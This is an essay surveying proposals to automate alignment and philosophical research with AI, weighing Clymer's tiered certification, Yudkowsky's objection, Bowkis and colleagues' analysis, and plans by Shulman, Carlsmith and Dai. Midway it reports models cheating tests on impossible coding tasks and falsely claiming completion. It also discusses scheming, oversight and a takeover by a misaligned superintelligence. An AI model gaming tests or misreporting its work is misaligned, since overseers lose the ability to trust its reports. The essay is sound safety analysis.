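Redwood Research recommends handing over when the systems are only a little above the minimum ability the job requires, rather than waiting for the most capable ones available. More capable systems are more likely to scheme, are harder to oversee, and can do more damage if they turn out to be untrustworthy.

Waiting for faster systems also saves little time, because the slow part is the human work of preparing the handover. The authors expect expert-level systems to run perhaps 30 times faster than people. Suppose the preparation takes four months and the systems then have a job that would take people 20 months. At 20 times human speed they finish in a month, and at 500 times in about a day, so the total falls only from five months to just over four. If the first systems conclude that a more capable successor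 would be better, they can build one.

Companies may prefer training a stronger system under human supervision to putting a weaker one in charge, because the first option sounds less frightening. *Types of Handoff to AIs* predicts that leaders will hand over trust too early and decisions too late.

The advice to hand over early is harder to follow when the job requires philosophy, because an AI system is ready only once its weakest essential skill is good enough. Companies have much stronger commercial reasons to improve coding than judgement on questions without feedback. If coding improves much faster, a company that waits for philosophy to catch up may end up with a system far beyond human experts at everything else. In their roadmap, Greenblatt and Larsen name hard-to-check conceptual research as the skill most likely to delay a handover, and say that AI systems are good at bluffing their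 way through philosophy. In one of their estimates, the speed-up in safety research equals the speed-up in AI research raised to the power 0.6, so when AI research runs 15 times faster, safety research runs only about 5 times faster (15^0.6 ≈ 5.1).

So there is a case for improving conceptual reasoning separately, ahead of other skills. Later in 2026, another writer reconstructed Greenblatt's reasoning with rough numbers. If a rival is three months away from a runaway process of AI improving AI, and dealing with this safely would take people 25 to 125 years of intellectual progress, the work must go 100 to 500 times faster than normal. If people have to understand and check everything, they might work 10 times faster with AI help. Human-level systems working without such checks could think 50 times faster than people and gain another factor of 3 by never stopping. Going from 1,000 workers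 to 100,000 might add a further factor of 10 to 20.

Multiplied together, these come to between 1,500 and 3,000, but speed and longer hours alone give only 150, which is enough for the 25-year job and well short of what the 125-year job needs. The 125-year job therefore also depends on whether a hundred times as many workers would get through the philosophy at least several times faster, and philosophical problems don't obviously divide up in a way that would allow this.

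In this picture, better conceptual reasoning lets the systems do more of the work that matters before the deadline. It also lets the company stop at a less capable model, which would be worse at scheming and perhaps less inclined to scheme. Stopping earlier leaves more time for testing.

The company has to take the opportunity, though. If it keeps training until a fixed date, the improvement may mainly produce a better schemer. If it never hands over, human checking remains the bottleneck and the extra skill adds risk for little gain. A reader suggested that a muddled system might have goals that conflict with ours without having noticed, and that better reasoning would help it notice. Carlsmith describes a similar failure, in which an honest system reasons its way into deception. The writer who did the reconstruction thinks Greenblatt's arguments are probably right, but warns that conclusions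 from a model with this many uncertain parts deserve suspicion.

Most of these calculations assume a company in a hurry. The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Greenblatt co-wrote, recommends what to do with more time. Rodriguez and Cox summarised it in 2026 for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. In the scenario, the United States and China make a verified deal to ban runaway AI development, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a cautious decade spent on alignment. People work for years with systems at about the level of human experts and can find out how good the systems' judgement is.

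Even then, the AI systems might not be competent enough at philosophy. A reader asked how they would settle questions such as what counts as torture, which the scenario leaves partly to them. A co-author replied that using AI to answer such questions was basically the right move, but agreed that making the systems philosophically competent enough might be very difficult and might not happen by default. The co-author wished the team had thought about this more carefully.

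## The objection that a chain cannot supply judgement its first judges lack

Eliezer Yudkowsky was among the readers who rejected the starting point of Clymer's plan. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and is one of the best-known advocates of the view that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. In a comment on Clymer's post, he asked how people who can't tell good arguments about AI safety from bad ones could end up with an AI system that they are right to trust on the subject. He wanted the answer to be a simple principle, because the mistake is hard to find in a big diagram with many parts. If the judges' verdicts are wrong, a system trained on them will learn to be wrong in the same way, a problem programmers call "garbage in, garbage out".

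### A panel that rewards its own mistake

Yudkowsky's example was Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety. In 2020 it published a forecast that transformative AI would arrive around 2050. Suppose the foundation wants an AI system that would honestly tell it if this forecast rested on little more than social conformity. It may train the system only on its own texts. Whenever it holds an essay contest on what it is getting wrong, its judges give the prize to somebody who reassures it that the danger is even smaller than it thinks. Yudkowsky asked how anyone could get from that pattern of approval to a system with better views than the foundation's.

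Other readers thought the example was unfair, because the forecast was a wide range centered around 2050. It gave roughly an 8% chance that such a system would be affordable to train by 2030, and 17% by 2036. Readers were still arguing about how wrong the forecast's foundation had been, even though events will eventually settle the question it addressed, whereas a panel that is wrong about ethics may never find out.

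The challenge doesn't depend on this foundation, and Yudkowsky said it applied equally to MIRI. On the ladder, the first judges might be a panel of philosophers who all underrate animal suffering. They grade only the reasoning, as the plan requires. But they think the premise that a fish's pain matters a great deal needs a defence, and they accept the opposite premise without one. An essay that starts from the first premise therefore loses a few marks for a gap in its argument. The first tier learns to count the missing defence as a gap and grades the second tier accordingly.

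The judges' shared bias matters because random mistakes would mostly cancel out over thousands of verdicts, and a system could end up more accurate than any of its judges. But if every judge makes the same mistake, the verdicts alone provide no way to distinguish it from a rule of good philosophy.

### Clymer's replies

Clymer agreed that training AI systems to tell people what they want to hear would fail. He suggested building agents that faithfully simulate a top human researcher doing a small amount of work, and used Yudkowsky as the example. A simulation of Yudkowsky working for 3 months would create a simulation of him working for 6 months, which would create one of him working for 12, and so on, reaching 64 years after eight doublings.

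Each simulation would face tasks only slightly harder than the ones it had already handled. Clymer bet that ten copies with 3 months each could check whether a 6-month version was as competent as it should be. As in his argument by induction, he relied on a varied population to catch small errors.

The system gets its judgement by copying a good thinker, so it doesn't have to learn from a bad panel's marks. But somebody has to choose whom to copy and decide whether the copy is faithful, and the panel in Yudkowsky's example would not have chosen Yudkowsky.

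He compared the scheme to people with an IQ of 60 controlling people with an IQ of 80, who control people with an IQ of 100, and so on up to 140, until the people at the bottom are genuinely in charge of a government and getting honest reports. Clymer answered that he wasn't proposing control, which he defined as restricting a system's options so that it can't act unsafely. In his scheme, each simulation controls the next one during short tests and then trusts it to build the one after. The last simulations could do something people don't want, but people would have good reason to expect that they won't.

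That is a reasonable answer to a worry about motives, but it helps less with a worry about judgement. Even if every assistant in the chain is honest, the first one promoted might only have sounded wise.

Another reader objected to the step from 3 months to 6. Adding workers doesn't speed up some computations much, so a group of researchers with 3 months each can't in general do what one researcher does in 6. If they work one after another, each has to fit everything they have understood into notes for the next. The reader added that Ought, a research organisation, had tried roughly this experiment years before and that it "did not work at all". *A note about differential technological development* raises a similar doubt about AI safety research, and gives Einstein's general relativity as an example of a result that is hard to reach without a lot of serial work.

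Judges on the ladder only have to grade, and grading may be easier to split among many judges than discovery is. Still, a hundred readers with a day each could all miss a contradiction between chapters 3 and 19 of a book, while one reader with a hundred days would probably notice it.

Clymer then conceded that the scheme was probably very inefficient. He had used it to illustrate how safety could survive several handovers. He expected companies instead to train smarter-than-human agents mainly on tasks with checkable answers, and add a little training on harder-to-check tasks at the end. The first agents would create smarter successors in much the same way and later find better methods.

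His critic replied that the plan now rested on a hope. Developers would train a system on questions with checkable answers, then trust it to judge whether the next system will turn out well for people, a question without a checkable answer. The small steps were supposed to avoid such a leap, but the plan now began with one.

Clymer finally answered that he would train agents to imitate how people improve their views over time. He would watch how a candidate responds to new evidence. If the candidate changes its mind as reasonably as the most reasonable people do, and isn't faking, then letting it think for a long time should turn out about as well as letting people do so.

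This is his most useful reply for the ladder, where philosophers are also supposed to grade the reasoning. Judges with bad opinions can sometimes recognise a good response to evidence, and people occasionally admit that an opponent has won an argument. But the foundation's judges might decide that an essayist is overreacting if she moves her forecast forward by ten years after one impressive demonstration. The reply works if the judges' sense of what is reasonable is much better than their opinions, and neither side gave evidence about how often that is true.

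Yudkowsky had also compared complicated plans of this kind to perpetual motion machines. He later explained that he was asking what the plan was, and that he didn't think it was impossible to get good behaviour that nobody can verify.

### Honest systems and wrong assessments

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) developed a related objection in much more detail in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They wrote it at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, and Clymer was one of the paper's reviewers.

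They model AI development as a series of agents. Agent N and some human researchers study how to make Agent N+1 safe, then produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that Agent N+1 isn't scheming. If the estimate is good enough, the developer puts Agent N+1 to work, partly on the assessment of Agent N+2. Human researchers do less of the work with each generation. Each assessment must also include an estimate of whether people will be able to judge Agent N+1's research well enough.

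The paper is about honest agents that produce a convincing but wrong assessment. It sets aside cases where a scheming agent sabotages this process, or where the researchers know they have failed to find a way to make the next agent safe.

This could happen because of "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks". A fuzzy task has no clear criteria for success. Some are easy to supervise. For example, most people can't define exactly what a bus looks like, but they can tell whether a photograph contains one. On fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise, human judgement is systematically flawed. Physicists in the 19th century widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, and they gave up the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905.

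Safety research is full of such tasks because researchers can't safely give a dangerous system a chance to cause a disaster and see if it does. They study substitutes instead, such as tests of honesty, and have to judge how much they can learn from the results.

An assessment can also go wrong even when every piece of research in it is sound. Suppose ten papers each suggest that Agent N+1 isn't scheming, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If these chances are independent, the probability that all ten mislead is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and the theory has a 10% chance of being false in a way that undermines every result. Then the probability that all ten mislead is about one in ten.

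Human research has these problems too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors in AI research are likely to be harder to spot:

1. Developers train agents to produce work that people approve of, so the errors that remain are concentrated among those that people miss.
2. Agents make mistakes that don't look like human ones. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test what the test is for. A human researcher probably wouldn't do this, and a reviewer might not think to look for it.
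3. Agents share training data, training methods and often the same learned parameters, which makes them more likely to go wrong together.
4. Agents produce far more research than people do. An assessment may draw on so much of it that nobody can see how the pieces depend on one another.
5. The arguments that a superintelligent system is safe may be ones that no human can follow.

Errors in recent models are also part of the argument. When researchers gave Claude Opus 4.7 impossible coding tasks, it tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such tasks in 29% of samples. Both models date from the first half of 2026. Researchers could count these failures because they knew the tasks were impossible, but nobody can produce a similar figure for essays on ethics.

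### Training towards what judges approve

The worry about approval is essentially Yudkowsky's. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI system writes 1,000 essays, 100 of them contain a serious error, and the judges catch 90 of those. Developers then train the system until the judges stop finding errors. It learns to avoid only the kinds of error the judges catch, so 10 of its next 1,000 essays still contain a serious error. The essays have improved, but the judges now catch none of the errors, and the system appears from their records to make no mistakes. If some of the remaining errors make an essay more persuasive, further training will make them more common.

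Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the paper, gave a similar example from the board game Go in an interview with 80,000 Hours in June 2026. If developers train a program only to beat one weak opponent, it learns moves that work against that opponent and loses badly to a strong one. Irving, a decent amateur, says he also gets worse when he plays too many weak opponents. The ladder replaces the judge at every tier, which should help, but each new judge learned what good philosophy is from the previous judge's marks.

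In a discussion of tests for scheming, a reader of Clymer's post suggested a partial remedy: developers could avoid training on a test and use it only to decide which training methods to keep. Another reader replied that a developer who tries enough methods will eventually find one that passes the test without preventing scheming, but both agreed that this would take longer than if developers trained on the test directly. On the ladder, one panel could give the marks that developers train on, and a second panel, whose marks never enter training, could decide which systems pass. This would expose tricks that work only on the first panel, but not mistakes that both panels make.

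People might also trust AI work less. One reader, commenting on a summary of *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, expected researchers to know that some AI-written research is bad without knowing which parts, and so to treat millions of AI papers as if they were worth thousands of human ones. Weak evidence would then be a bigger problem than false confidence. This seems plausible while people are still reading the papers, but AI systems in later tiers would have to make the same adjustment themselves, and they might not know that they need to.

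### From safety assessments to philosophy

Philosophy consists almost entirely of fuzzy tasks, so the core of the argument carries over. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith (2025) observes that a lot of safety research looks like normal science, and he is fairly optimistic about judging that research because people have a good record of judging normal science. Philosophers have no comparable record, since nobody can say how often they were right, so this reason for optimism does not carry over.

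Optimising for approval is probably a bigger problem for the ladder than for safety research. The ladder trains each tier up to the limit of its judges' competence, where the judges begin to miss things. The whole purpose of the upper tiers is also to produce arguments that people can't follow, whereas in safety research such arguments are a possibility that people could try to avoid.

Volume matters less in philosophy, because an argument can fit on a page and a reader can check it without knowing the author's hidden motives. In the argument about Aunt Dahlia, everything needed to find the faulty premise is in the text. This makes some individual errors easier to catch than errors in research on scheming. But a certificate covers more than one argument, so graders have to infer from a sample of essays how well a system will reason about questions they never asked. That inference is as indirect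 as the ones safety researchers make.

The largest difference is what happens after a mistake. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026), a note for colleagues at the same institute, Griffin describes a trade-off between safe and direct feedback. Researchers can test a drug in a petri dish, which is safe but may not reveal much, or give it to a patient, who may die if it fails. For superintelligent AI, the direct test is to build it and see whether it causes a catastrophe. Irving makes the same point with a hypothetical in which 20% of new systems turn out less capable than their developers thought and 20% turn out to be misaligned. The developers will notice the weak systems, lose a generation and try again, but nobody can try again after a misaligned superintelligence takes over.

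Philosophy has no direct test, not even a dangerous one, so an error could last forever. But a false belief about ethics harms nobody until somebody acts on it, and philosophers can correct errors without a disaster, as they did when they gave up logical positivism after years of argument. The claim that repeated attempts can't correct the errors therefore applies to philosophy only when people act on a verdict in a way they can't undo, for example by deleting millions of digital minds because a certified system judged that they feel nothing. This part of the objection would apply much less to people who used the ladder slowly, and mainly for advice, than to a company in the middle of a handover.

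Correction by argument also needs critics who don't share the mistake. Another reader of the summary cited the models banks used before 2008 to price bundles of loans. The mathematics was sound, but the analysts had estimated how often loans fail together from a period when house prices only rose. Better ways of combining the models' results wouldn't have helped, because nobody involved had a reason to question the data they all started from. The same reader described aircraft that flew into the ground in the 1980s and 1990s while their autopilots worked as specified. It took researchers from outside the engineering profession to recognize that pilots were misunderstanding what the automation was doing.

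This objection is a serious difficulty for tier-by-tier certification. Each tier passes only the successors that meet its standards, so a system that rejected those standards for good reasons would probably fail. Several independent chains would help only if their first judges disagreed about something important.

### What might help

Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents must learn to do hard-to-supervise tasks reliably and that human approval alone can't teach them to, but not that automated research is hopeless. Choosing judges more carefully, training them and organising their discussions would improve the marks, as when Cooper and colleagues' raters spent a day talking through their differences. But Bowkis and colleagues expect these measures to fall short because human judgement has limits that no procedure removes.

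One alternative is to train agents on an easier task and rely on the skill carrying over. An agent could learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it can then design a better one. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty well, the agent may only learn to predict bad tests. And if people can't evaluate the harder task, they can't tell whether the skill has carried over. The authors think this approach requires either a much better theory of how AI systems generalise or another way to check the harder task.

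The other alternative is scalable oversight, which could provide that check by breaking a hard judgement into easier ones. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue opposite sides and a person may only have to decide one disputed step. That suits an argument that fails because of a single bad premise, but it is less suited to a question like how much weight to give future generations, where the answer depends on many considerations that rest on overlapping intuitions. The authors say that existing methods can't properly recombine judgements that depend on one another in this way, and that some of the smaller judgements will remain hard.

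In the interview, Irving described another weakness of debate. At OpenAI, Beth Barnes had people debate physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. Dishonest debaters found that they could win with a long, complicated argument containing a flaw that neither side could locate. The honest debater could only say that something was wrong somewhere, and the dishonest one could reply that a real flaw would be easy to point out. Irving says there is still no good solution. Philosophers know the same problem from the ontological argument, which tries to prove that God exists from the definition of God. Many people are sure that it must fail, but they disagree about where.

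Irving and Jacob Pfau, his co-author on the paper, have since helped found Resolution, a nonprofit that aims to automate safety research anyway. Its founders describe this as "possible, if not necessarily in time". They plan to pursue many lines of research at once and rely heavily on mathematical theory, because proofs and experiments can each expose false progress that the other would miss. They admit that people acquire research judgement through long experience and mentoring, and that nobody knows how to transfer it to AI systems deliberately. Irving would also like AI companies to slow down now. Some safe methods may be two to ten times slower than unsafe ones, and he doubts that companies racing each other would choose them.

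Slowing down would help philosophers at least as much as safety researchers, because outside critics would have more time to object before anyone acted on a verdict. The mathematics would help them less. A proof can show that a set of ethical principles is inconsistent, but people still have to judge which principle to give up.

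## Two other routes: testing methods on checkable questions, and explaining philosophy first

If the first human judges share a blind spot, every later tier may inherit it. Carl Shulman, a researcher who has worked out detailed scenarios for superhuman AI, has a plan that doesn't require philosophers to grade anything. Wei Dai, a computer engineer best known for his work on cryptography and digital currency, thinks both tiered certification and plans like Shulman's are premature because nobody yet understands what makes philosophical reasoning good.

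### Shulman's plan

Developers first train several superintelligent systems, each with a different "epistemic constitution", meaning a set of rules for forming beliefs. Bentham's Bulldog, who describes the plan, suggests that one system might give intuitions a lot of weight and another very little. One might prefer simple theories and another theories that fit the data closely. Among systems that use intuitions, some could rely on verdicts about particular cases, such as whether it is wrong to kill one person to save five, and others on general principles.

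The developers then test all the systems on questions in mathematics, physical science and forecasting. They put the philosophical questions to the systems with the most successful constitutions and trust the answers.

Shulman's plan therefore grades systems against the facts, where the ladder uses human philosophers as judges. If a panel of philosophers underrated animal suffering, a system would gain nothing by sharing that opinion. People still choose the constitutions and the test questions. They might leave out the best constitution by mistake, but they can't make a bad forecaster win by agreeing with it.

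Shulman told 80,000 Hours in 2024 that he expects AI to extend expert advice to areas that people now treat as matters of subjective judgement, including philosophy. He thinks progress on such questions is possible because some people do better on them than others, for example at forecasting. He warned that people who cherish a religious or ethical view might ask for AI systems that protect it, and that companies might then sell systems with a "contorted epistemology", which reason one way about whether code will run and another way about the cherished view. He proposes instead to apply the rules that worked on checkable questions to ethics as well.

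### Does the winning method carry over?

The plan assumes that the rules that work best on checkable questions also work best on philosophical ones. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that this may be false. Good reasoning about checkable questions might mostly consist of finding simple theories that fit the data, and good reasoning about ethics might not.

Suppose that, under a constitution, a theory's score is the number of observations it gets wrong plus a penalty *λ* for each principle it needs, and the lowest score wins. One moral theory has a single principle and conflicts with three of our intuitions, so it scores 3 + *λ*. Another has four principles and conflicts with one intuition, so it scores 1 + 4*λ*. The simpler theory wins whenever *λ* is above 2/3.

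Forecasting tests could show which value of *λ* produces the best forecasts. Penalizing complexity helps in forecasting because real data contain random errors, and a complicated theory tends to fit the errors as well as the pattern. The noisier the data, the larger the penalty should be. To choose *λ* for ethics, we would need to know how noisy our moral intuitions are, and we can't learn that from a record of good forecasts. So a system could use the same general method in both fields and still have the wrong value of *λ* for one of them.

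The tests also can't distinguish constitutions that differ only on questions the tests don't cover. Two systems could predict elections equally well even if only one thinks an insect's pain matters. Neutral graders on the ladder have the same trouble distinguishing systems that reason well from different starting points. Bentham's Bulldog hopes that training for superintelligence would make intuitions generally more accurate. For instance, people neglect the scale of a problem because they can't picture it, and a superintelligent system presumably wouldn't. Such training would help where a known bias distorts an intuition, but it is less clear that anyone's view of insects rests on a bias that training would remove.

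The essay also suggests combining the views of several winners, so that the quirks of one constitution don't determine the future of the universe. This would dilute quirks that only one winner has, but not those that all the winners share.

There is little direct evidence on whether methods carry over from checkable questions to philosophy. The results of Cooper and colleagues' ranking test are mixed, since reasoning at length barely helped but more capable models generally did better. The test also did not include a comparison of different constitutions, which Shulman's plan would require.

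Bentham's Bulldog's main reply is that nothing better is available. If methods that are accurate in every other field don't make a superintelligent system good at philosophy, it is hard to see how anyone could be assured that its philosophical answers are right. A reader on Forethought's newsletter agreed about the lack of assurance but thought we could still improve on the plan by thinking carefully about how philosophy differs from checkable fields and adjusting for any differences that matter.

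Bentham's Bulldog then proposed that the systems should also get the right answers in philosophical cases where we are confident of them. The reader wanted more than this, writing that "epistemology is about more than extrapolating from labeled examples." We can ask whether the basic rules a system follows are plausible in themselves, without looking at its record. One could call a plausible rule another kind of "right answer", but we would still need a method for deciding which answers to label as right.

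Both changes bring back the human judge whom the plan had removed. The panel that underrates animal suffering would probably be confident that fish matter very little, and would add that to the test cases. Judging the rules seems somewhat safer, because people can't always tell where a general rule will lead. The same panel might approve the rule "give no weight to whether a creature looks like you" and only later discover what it implies about fish.

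Still, the claim that "ethics is different, so we should reason about it differently" could be a careful philosopher's adjustment or an excuse from one of the contorted products Shulman describes. People could guard against such excuses by agreeing on which adjustments to allow before they see any of the systems' answers.

Another reader thought the contrast between philosophy and science was mistaken, because evidence can make a claim more or less likely even if it can never prove or disprove it. For example, we believe that stars still exist after they pass out of view because we have a well-tested model of physics in which the edge of the visible universe depends only on how fast things recede and how fast light travels. Philosophers didn't have to work this out by pure thought, and the reader says the same is true of ethics.

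If so, Shulman's plan looks much better, because the winning systems would be using their strongest skill. But the astronomer takes a theory that has passed thousands of tests and extends it slightly beyond what we can see. Nobody has an ethical theory with a comparable record, so it is unclear what the systems would be extending.

A third reader predicted that superintelligent AI will tell us that moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths, is false, and that philosophers such as Bentham's Bulldog will refuse to believe it. The plan doesn't say what to do if this happens. Testing the method is pointless if people accept only the answers they like, but accepting every answer leaves them with no protection if the method doesn't carry over from checkable questions to philosophy.

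### Automating the checkable research first

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith proposes a similar order of work for AI safety. He sorts research by how people evaluate it. "Number go up" research has a clear measure to improve, such as how well a model predicts text. Normal science has experiments and formal methods, though people still have to interpret the results. People can evaluate conceptual research, such as philosophy, only by thinking and arguing about it.

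Carlsmith would first focus on automating the research that experiments and formal methods can check, up to the level of the best human experts. Those automated researchers could then do a huge amount of work on how to evaluate conceptual research, which would make conceptual research safer to automate too.

He distinguishes between evaluating a piece of work and evaluating the process that produced it. To judge a textbook on string theory, you could check the equations or find out who wrote it and how. The second approach becomes more important as the work gets harder to check. For an AI system, it means trying to predict how the system will behave on tasks we can't evaluate from how it behaves on tasks we can.

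Shulman's plan assumes a favourable answer to that question, while Carlsmith wants researchers to investigate it. Automated researchers could run many experiments on how trained behaviour generalises. They could test many versions of debate and other kinds of scalable oversight, including some that people haven't thought of. They could also study a model's internal computations to learn what causes its answers.

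Carlsmith admits that some of these experiments are hardest to run in fields like philosophy, where the truth is harder to establish and experts agree less about which work is good. The experiments might also show that scalable oversight doesn't extend very far. A giant team of ordinary online workers probably couldn't assess a new result in string theory, even if someone divided the task into small pieces and AI systems debated each one. Human string theorists might likewise be unable to assess superhuman string theory.

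He is cautiously optimistic about the first stage because he thinks people can build AI systems that match top human safety researchers without major conceptual advances that can't be checked. But he expects such advances to matter in getting from there to safe superintelligence.

One reader of the essay thought even the first stage depended on conceptual work. Researchers often don't measure what they think they are measuring, and discovering this usually takes conceptual insight. For example, a tool that seems to detect careful reasoning inside a model might instead detect a confident style, and more experiments with the same tool would repeat the mistake. Good experimenters catch errors like this, so the objection doesn't rule out the plan, but it makes checkable research much harder to separate from conceptual research.

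### Dai's case for understanding philosophy first

Even if Carlsmith's researchers learned to predict exactly how a system would reason about ethics, someone would still have to decide whether that was a good way to reason. Dai thinks nobody can judge this yet. He wants people to make progress first on metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how it works.

In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), Dai describes philosophy as a slow method that seems to work on an extremely wide range of confusing questions. He would like to understand it at least as well as we understand what mathematicians and scientists do.

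He compares philosophy to a theoretical computer that can revise its output. The computer counts as solving a problem if it eventually writes down the right answer and never changes it again, but an observer can't tell whether the current answer is final. Philosophers also keep revising their answers as new arguments come in, so a grader can't wait for the finished answer and compare an AI system's answer with it. And if you don't know how the computer works, you can't be sure that a copy trained on its past output will settle on the same answers.

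Dai divides philosophical reasoning into three activities: proposing ideas and arguments, evaluating them, and being changed by the experience in ways that affect the first two. Developers might manage to train a system to evaluate arguments and then search for those it rates highest, which is close to what the ladder does.

Dai thinks that approach has some chance of working, but he sees no grounds for confidence, because it leaves out the other two activities. There is little data on how philosophers come up with ideas, and even less on the changes inside their minds. A philosopher who has been fooled by a clever analogy may trust all analogies a little less afterward, without ever writing this down. A system trained on that philosopher's published verdicts could detect the shift in them but not the reason for it.

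He made a related argument in *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024). Image generators at the time often drew hands with four or six fingers, partly because their training data contained few clear pictures of hands. This was never a very deep problem, because we understand the anatomy, developers can photograph more hands, and anybody can spot a badly drawn one. Good examples of philosophy are also scarce, and a lot of poor writing is called philosophy, but philosophy has none of these advantages. Dai later added that image generators had become much better at hands, which we would expect from his argument.

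A reader asked why AI systems wouldn't become good at philosophy by default, by learning from the existing literature and human feedback. The reader argued that people wouldn't employ AI mathematicians that were bad at mathematics, and wouldn't willingly hand power to AI systems they knew were bad at philosophy. Dai replied that he was uncertain about many of the reader's questions, and that this uncertainty left a lot of room for risk. He has since explained how people might fail to notice the problem. Almost nobody trusts current systems to do philosophy, but if the systems seemed to improve without really improving, many more people would trust them, and it could be hard to persuade those people otherwise.

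Another reader of the 2019 essay suggested a middle course. Developers could build many models of philosophical reasoning and compare them with one another and with human reasoning kept out of the training data. They would take an action only if most of the models rated it acceptable. Dai thought this seemed "much riskier" than what he had in mind. There could be whole classes of philosophical problems that nobody has noticed yet, and every model might fail on them without anyone knowing to test for them. He would rather put the best philosophers and AI researchers in a safe environment where they could work without time pressure.

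The same reader had asked how anyone would know they had solved metaphilosophy. Dai's standard, an understanding as good as the one we have of mathematics and science, describes the goal but gives no way to tell when we have reached it. A theory of good philosophy would itself be philosophy, so people would have to assess it with the same poorly understood methods it was supposed to explain. If people can recognise the right theory with those methods, it is fair to ask why they can't use them to recognise a competent AI system. The best answer may be that people need to get the theory right only once, and can take their time, while a ladder requires a new judgement at every tier.

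### Is philosophy one more science?

Shulman and Dai discussed their disagreement in 2023. Shulman argued that well-aligned AI could take the processes that make science and prediction markets imperfectly self-correcting, make them far cheaper, and apply them to every kind of question, including philosophy. AI systems could cross-examine one another, and people could check them for consistency and against test sets and forecasts. He expected this to produce strong agreement if it worked.

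Part of Dai's answer appears in *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026). He thinks we understand how science works much better than how philosophy works, and that the methods people use in the two don't look very similar. So he would find it "suspicious" if the same AI methods worked equally well for both. He also said he would have to discount Shulman's ideas until he saw a reasonably detailed write-up, because most new ideas in this area fail and people tend to be overconfident about their own.

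Another participant asked whether it was a coincidence that Dai was good at both philosophy and cryptography. Dai replied that many people are far better than he is at technical work but far worse at philosophy. He said cryptographers have to be highly intelligent and careful, but most of them, as far as he can tell, are not particularly good philosophers. He concluded that philosophy takes something extra, perhaps good philosophical intuitions.

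This matters for Shulman's plan because a test of intelligence and care would pass all the cryptographers. But Dai's observation is compatible with a strong connection between skill in cryptography and skill in philosophy. Suppose one person in 1,000 is a good philosopher, compared with one cryptographer in 50. Cryptographers would then be 20 times as likely as people in general to be good philosophers, but 98% of them still wouldn't be. Success on checkable questions could likewise be useful evidence but far too weak to certify a system.

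Timothy Williamson, a former professor of logic at Oxford, takes the opposing view. He holds that philosophy, like mathematics, is a science but not a natural one. It has its own methods, but it differs from other sciences no more than they differ from each other. Theoretical physics, he suggests, might be closer to philosophy than to experimental physics. He also thinks philosophy advances through the small contributions of thousands of researchers, some great and some mediocre, rather than depending on a few visionaries.

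If Williamson is right, AI systems that can carry out the methods of the other sciences should also be able to do philosophy, and many copies could work on small problems at the same time. The 2026 essay draws this conclusion, but its author thinks Dai is more likely to be right. The author isn't confident about this and had leaned towards Williamson six months earlier.

Dai responded to the essay by comparing philosophy with science and mathematics. Science has *Solomonoff induction*, an idealised rule for learning from data. It takes every computer program that could have produced the observations so far and gives an *n*-bit program a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one. It then predicts the next observation by a weighted vote of the programs. No computer could carry this out in full, but it describes fairly precisely what ideal learning might look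 like. Mathematics has logic and set theory. Dai says there is "nothing even remotely like them for philosophy", and asks why that should be if philosophy is just another science.

Perhaps we stop calling a subject philosophy once we know how to study it. Physics and logic left philosophy this way, so the questions that remain are the ones that still lack a method. This would explain the gap without any deep difference between philosophy and science. But it doesn't help much with tier-by-tier certification, which is meant for those remaining questions.

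Another reader replaced the word "philosophy" with "religion" throughout a summary of Williamson's claims and found that nearly all of them sounded just as acceptable. Williamson's actual arguments are more detailed. He usually takes a supposed difference between philosophy and science and tries to show that it misdescribes one of them or is minor. But the reader's main point was about feedback, which doesn't depend on what we call philosophy. AI systems that decided that 2 + 2 = 5 wouldn't accomplish much, but nothing except people would stop them if they decided that it was good to spread some strange creed.

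The history of science counts somewhat against Dai's demand for a theory. Newton published his laws of motion in 1687, nearly three centuries before Ray Solomonoff worked out his rule in the 1960s. Scientists could do excellent work without a formal account of their methods because experiments exposed many of their mistakes. So the lack of such an account doesn't show that AI systems can't do philosophy well. The lack is a bigger problem for certifying them, because without experiments, a theory of good reasoning is one of the few things a judge could check a system against.

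### Is there time?

Dai has estimated that solving metaphilosophy may take decades or longer, judging from the pace of similar fields such as the philosophy of mathematics. Few people were working on it when he wrote *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* in 2023. Of the four people he knew whose views he described, one expected the first advanced AI to create digital copies of human minds, which could then take over the philosophy. Another had an idea for making AI philosophically competent and was fairly sure it would work, but was too busy to write it up. More people work on AI and philosophy now, but projects such as Cooper and colleagues' dataset mostly measure how well systems do, and don't explain what good philosophy is.

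A reader of the 2023 post thought people would probably die within a few years without rapid progress on regulation and AI safety, and so considered metaphilosophy "important, but not (as) urgent". The reader also doubted that thinking hard in isolation was the way to make progress on it, arguing that people are bad at long chains of abstract reasoning without regular contact with reality. The reader therefore expected to learn more about philosophy from building a company. Dai found this hard to understand and asked which philosophical questions building a company would answer.

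The reader also suspected that there might be no correct way to do philosophy. Dai has considered this possibility and wishes more people would study it. A third participant pointed out that it could make the work more urgent, because if there is no correct method for an AI system to discover, people have to choose the methods they endorse before they delegate to systems smarter than they are.

Others would leave philosophy for later. One reader argued that if the first powerful AI systems avoid taking control away from people, there will be time afterwards for philosophy on an industrial scale. Redwood Research's plan to reserve the largest questions of value for humans has a similar aim. Dai replies that some philosophical decisions can't wait. During a fast transition, an AI system may have to decide how to respond to a threat or whether to accept a change to its own reasoning. If its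 users are confused about the same questions, it can't rely on asking them.

In a 2026 interview for Forethought, Fin Moorhouse and Dai discussed whether the wisdom of leading AI systems will inevitably lag dangerously behind their skill at coding, mathematics and science, and whether a good future requires philosophers to agree or well-designed institutions would be enough. If institutions could keep most decisions reversible, an AI system's philosophical mistakes would do less damage, and people could rely on it with weaker evidence of its competence.

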